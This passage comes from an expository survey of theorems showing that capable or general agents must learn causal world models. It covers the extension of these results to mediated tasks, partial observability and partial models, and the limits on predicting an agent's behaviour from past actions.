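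The argument is valid, but among agents that are not told what has changed, the exact theorem applies only to those that can find out, for instance from fresh data. An agent with no evidence about the change has to use the same policy in every environment, and the assumptions guarantee that no single policy is optimal in all of them.

Richens and Everitt were wary of assuming their conclusion. Transportability theory, an existing field, studies what causal knowledge is needed to carry conclusions from one environment to another. It takes for granted that the learner's assumptions have the form of a causal graph, so it cannot show that a learner with other assumptions, such as a neural network, needs causal knowledge. The new theorem makes no assumption about how the agent finds its policies.

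### A hidden causal problem in training data

In transfer learning, a system trained in some environments must do well in another with little or no new data. If a training method could turn a set of data into low-regret policies for every local intervention, an observer could apply the recovery procedure to those policies and obtain the causal model. The data and the method's assumptions must therefore together have been enough to identify that model. Richens and Everitt say in their slides that transfer learning contains "a hidden causal discovery problem".

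The clinic's records, for example, fit equally well whether disease causes fever or fever causes disease. No training method can guarantee good diagnoses after every intervention from those records alone. A network whose design happened to assume the right direction would succeed, but it would fail in a clinic with identical records and the opposite causal direction. A modest amount of extra data could be enough, such as thermometer readings from a ward where doctors have cured the disease, even without any diagnoses. If fever is rarer there, disease causes fever. Researchers can therefore use what they already know about when causal structure is identifiable to work out when transfer learning is impossible.

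### A more precise good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often take to mean that any good controller of a system must have a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem strictly proves only that some optimal regulator's action is a deterministic function of the system's state. A regulator that always does the same thing meets this condition. Richens and Everitt present their own result as a more precise, causal version, because it specifies what the model contains and how its accuracy depends on the agent's performance.

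The new theorem is also narrower in that it covers only unmediated tasks, where the agent's actions don't affect the system, whereas regulators usually act on the system they regulate. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to mediated tasks because the restriction mainly simplified the proofs, and later work has pursued this extension.

### Getting causal models out of capable agents

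Critics called safety methods built on causal models impractical because such models are hard to learn. Richens and Everitt answer that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned one, and that their procedure shows how to extract it. They hope extracting such models could also help scientists understand systems whose behavior AI predicts well but does not explain. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins accurately but, according to one study, has not improved understanding of how proteins fold.

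The reply doesn't cover methods that need answers to counterfactual questions, such as those for counterfactual fairness. In their slides, Richens and Everitt place the theorem at the level of interventions in Pearl's hierarchy, and a model that lets us answer every question at that level almost always leaves some counterfactual questions open.

Extraction is also far from routine, because the observer needs a list of the relevant variables, the agent's utility function and, in the proof, unlimited exact access to the agent's policy. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments extraction would take if each revealed only one action. An experimenter could at least describe the interventions to a language model in text, as the *Illustrated Summary* suggests. But the theorem guarantees an accurate model of the world only if the agent's regret is small. For a less reliable system, the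 procedure would show what the system's choices imply about causes and effects, including its mistakes about them.

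## Agents that act on their environment and pursue many goals

The 2024 theorem covers only unmediated tasks, in which the agent's action doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. This excludes most of control engineering and nearly all reinforcement learning, where an action is usually worth taking because of the situation it leads to. Work published in 2025 closed this gap in two ways. Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan of Oregon State University still considered agents facing shifts in their environment, but let the agents' actions affect it. Richens, Everitt and two colleagues instead studied agents that pursue many goals in a fixed environment.

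### When actions change the world

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that an agent that adapts to distributional shifts must have learned the causal model of its environment, even if its decisions influence that environment. Their example is a factory robot that handles tools, moves around and transforms products.

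Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm recovers the model by querying an optimal policy oracle, which returns the best policy for any shift the observer describes. The observer can also give the algorithm causal relationships that are already known. Because it relies on the oracle, the algorithm requires the same assumptions as the exact version of the 2024 theorem, namely that the agent is optimal and knows which shift has happened. Under some conditions, one such agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply the result to sequences of decisions by an agent that observes only part of its environment.

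### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must know if its environment never changes but it can pursue any of a large set of goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an approximate table of these transition probabilities.

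A goal consists of sub-goals, each of which the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence, and a goal can offer several sequences as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may either carry out the steps of a repair in order or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ if its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance for every goal of depth up to $n$. If the best possible chance is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.72.

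The proof extracts the transition probabilities by making the agent choose between two goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot pushes a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the robot a choice. It can raise its left arm and succeed if the door then opens at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or raise its right arm and succeed if the door opens more than $k$ times. The robot can always shut the door and try again, and it has no deadline, so only its first move and the door affect its chances. For $k=6$, the door opens more than six times with probability 0.65, so the best robot raises its right arm. For $k=7$, the door opens at most seven times with probability 0.62, so the best robot raises its left. The robot switches at seven out of ten, which gives the estimate 0.7. The observer varies $k$ much as the observer in the garden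 example varied the odds of a mixture.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may raise the wrong arm whenever the worse alternative is at least half as likely as the better one. It could switch at six, seven or eight, so the estimate would lie between 0.6 and 0.8. In general, the policy determines an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ with

$$|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

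The first move uses one sub-goal and each push uses two, so a goal of depth $n$ allows $(n-1)/2$ pushes. The bound is the standard deviation of the share of successes in that many pushes, divided by $\sqrt{1-\delta}$. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, it is about 0.11 at depth 50 and 0.03 at depth 500. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have information accurate to within 0.10 if it maintains that rate up to depth 500. A competent agent may still know little about rare events, because if the true probability is 0.01, the bound at depth 500 and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.007, or two thirds of the true value.

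Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find the goal. The new result shows how to find the world model from the policy and the goal. Richens and colleagues present it as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model. They conclude that every way of building a general agent involves learning a world model. Like the 2024 result, this one concerns the information in the policy, so engineers can still build a general agent without a separate model inside it, but doing so doesn't make the learning problem any easier.

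Agents that pursue only immediate goals need not learn a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that if every goal must be met straight after the first action, even an optimal policy yields no useful bound on any transition probability. For example, if pushing a door opens it more often than pulling, the agent should push, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The agent's choices can reveal the probabilities themselves only when its goals involve repeated attempts.

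The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random actions, and longer records made the agents more competent. They retrained the agent ten times, on different records of the same length. At every goal depth, the agents failed some goals completely, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee of the procedure's accuracy. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents mastered deeper goals. Agents that performed well on average were therefore enough for the procedure to work, at least in an environment this small.

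### New goals and new environments

An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. Suppose the state of the clinic each morning is whether a patient has the disease and whether they have a fever. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination tomorrow, given today's combination and the treatment. An agent that knows these probabilities can plan for any goal in that clinic. But they are almost always consistent both with the disease causing the same morning's fever and with the fever causing the disease. If a vaccine then gives everyone a fever, the agent needs to know which one causes the other.

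Richens and colleagues think this hints at a version of Pearl's hierarchy for agents, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. Transition probabilities contain some causal knowledge because they describe the effects of the agent's own actions. Exactly how much an agent needs to handle many goals is still an open question.

### Random choices, hidden states and average performance

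The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions but requires a failure rate below one half. This is because an agent that tossed a coin over every either-or question would have a failure rate of at most one half, and its choices would reveal nothing. The new bound is also looser. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 501, it is about 0.046, compared with 0.033 in the original theorem.

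The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if all states look identical to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and try the right action as often as the goal requires. When it makes its first move, it only has to know which alternative is more likely, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that an agent may not need to know the underlying world if its goals refer to what it observes, and that the result might fail if delay carried a penalty.

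Cifuentes also found simpler questions for agents that don't choose at random. For example, the robot could choose between trying to open the sticky door three times in a row and succeeding each time, or trying once and failing. Three openings in a row have probability 0.343 and one failure has probability 0.3, so the robot should prefer the three openings. Four openings in a row have probability 0.24, so it should prefer one failure to four openings. From these two choices, we can infer that the door opens with probability between 0.68 and 0.72. With such questions, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, which is faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

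Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the worst-case failure rate with an average over the either-or questions, which fits the agents in the 2025 experiment better. For one choice of constants, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most about

$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt n} + 1.5\,\bar\delta,$$

where $n$ is now the number of attempts and $\bar\delta$ is the average regret as a share of the best possible success rate. The second term doesn't shrink with depth. An average regret of 0.1 leaves a possible error of 0.15 however deep the goals are, and other constants can bring this down only to about 0.1. Some such cost seems unavoidable, since an agent may know most of its environment perfectly and the rest not at all.

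Nayebi also proved that an observer who recovers the transition probabilities exactly still cannot determine counterfactuals. Suppose two medicines each cure half of all patients. They may cure the same half or opposite halves, and the probabilities are identical in both cases. A patient whom the first medicine failed to cure would have been cured by the second only if the halves are opposite. An agent does not need to know which case it is in to always pick the better medicine.

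When the environment's states are hidden, Nayebi has the agent bet on its future observations. Plain bets show only which outcome is likelier, so the agent chooses between each bet and a lottery with known odds, and its choices show the probability itself. With ten lotteries per bet, a perfect agent's choices give the probability with a typical error of at most 0.05. This method measures predictions about what the agent will see, but in general it doesn't recover the hidden states or the transitions between them.

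### Changes the agent must detect for itself

In all of these results, the agent receives a description of its goal or of the shift. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that know their goal but must work out from experience which of several environments they are in. Suppose two environments call for incompatible actions in the same state, and every near-optimal agent is likely enough to pass through that state in both. Yamin and colleagues proved that a near-optimal agent's memory must then differ between the two environments when it reaches that state.

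The researchers illustrated this with a corridor that leads to a fork. One of two environments swaps the controls for up and down. An agent without memory reached the correct end in 19% of trials, worse than the 50% it could have achieved by picking an arm at random. An agent that could see its last few steps succeeded in 88%, and one that received the environment's label succeeded every time. When agents first reached the fork, the researchers could not identify the environment from the agents' internal states, because the corridor offers no clue. Once the agents with memory had tried an arm and come back, the researchers could identify it with at least 97% accuracy.

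A difference in memory is much less than a world model. To decode transition probabilities from memory, Yamin and colleagues assume that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of each action for a set of extra goals, each of which tests a prediction one step ahead. The value of an action for such a goal is an average over its possible next states, so this is close to assuming the world model itself. Near-optimal performance alone requires the agent to remember only which environment it is in, and only where that affects the best action.

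### Models of part of the world

No realistic agent handles every goal in its environment. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) therefore considered only *afforded* actions, which reliably achieve what the agent intends. For example, picking up a block is afforded when a robot's hand is next to it but not when the hand is across the room. They proved that an agent that plans well with its afforded actions must have a model of those actions' effects. The theorem does not require the agent to know what other actions would do.

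Their guarantee holds only with high probability. Suppose the agent has at most a 10% chance of exceeding a regret of 0.1 on any given task of depth 500. The chance that an estimate is wrong by more than 0.045 is then at most about 1.5%. This calculation assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, which is doubtful because an agent with a false belief about one door will probably fail many of the questions about that door.

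A partial model can also make planning much faster. If a task takes five steps, an agent that considers 20 actions at each step has 3.2 million sequences to search, while one that considers four has 1,024. The shorter list might omit an action the task requires, so Khetarpal and colleagues keep a small probability of trying the others. In simulated tasks with three blocks, a language model that predicted the effects of only the afforded actions found a solution in an average of 2.75 searches. When the same model considered every action, it found no solution within the limit of four searches. These tests show that partial models are useful for planning, but they don't test the theorem, because the predictions came from prompting the language model and not from a model extracted from an agent's policy.

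In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a further reason to settle for partial models. They proved that if an agent's choices depend only on its goal and the current state, and fall short of optimal, no fixed failure rate below 1 can hold at every depth. Shortfalls multiply across sub-goals, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on one sub-goal would do less than 1% as well as possible on a goal that repeats it 500 times. The 2025 theorem remains true for any fixed depth, but its guarantee of unlimited accuracy at a constant failure rate doesn't apply to such agents.

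Lu and colleagues instead check one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1 on these goals, their error bound is 0.04 at $n=50$, compared with 0.11 in the 2025 theorem. But part of their bound doesn't shrink with depth, so the two are about equal at $n=500$ and the older one is better beyond that. More seriously, their filter needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions to certify. An auditor can therefore use the method to check whether an agent knows facts that the auditor has already measured, but not to learn new facts from the agent.

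The audit can still be useful. In a simulated maze with 625 cells, the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops.

### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Richens and colleagues share the hope, expressed in 2024, that models extracted from capable agents will make AI systems safer, for instance by letting people check an AI's plans before it acts. They add that these models become more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks. But safety researchers also want to know what an agent will do in situations where nobody has tested it, and a model of the environment does not predict the agent's behavior.

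Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how well an observer can predict what an agent will do next from its past behaviour. They assume that the agent maximises its expected utility according to some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in training. Even so, the observer often can't tell what the agent will do.

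In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and knows how well each works. Blood pressure takes one of two values, and 40% of patients have the value 1. The AI then meets patients who also take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything in the training data but differ on these patients. In the first model, treatment 1 works for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The AI's past behaviour fits both models, but it will choose treatment 1 if it has the first and treatment 0 if it has the second.

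The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if

$$P_1(\text{pressure } 1, \text{success}) + P_0(\text{pressure } 1, \text{failure}) > 1,$$

where the subscripts stand for the treatment and the probabilities come from training. In the example the sum is only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Neither term can exceed the share of patients who already had that blood pressure, so the observer can't rule out either treatment unless the share is above one half. Behaviour is therefore most informative about new settings that resemble common cases in training. If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the observer can rule out nothing, whatever the data.

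An observer can narrow the possibilities by seeing the agent in several environments or knowing part of the causal graph. But Bellot and colleagues proved that, even in the training environment, behaviour never shows whether an agent believes its decisions are counterfactually fair, because any behaviour is compatible with both a belief in perfect fairness and a belief in substantial unfairness.

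None of this contradicts the extraction theorems. The observer in the 2024 theorem sees the agent's policy under every shift, including the second drug, and so has nothing left to predict about them. The 2025 procedure covers only goals in the original environment. For the medical AI, it could at best recover how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and outcome. Those frequencies are the same in both causal models, so the extracted model would not show which treatment the system will choose for patients who take the second drug. To find out, somebody would have to test the system on such patients, perhaps in simulation, or examine its internal workings.
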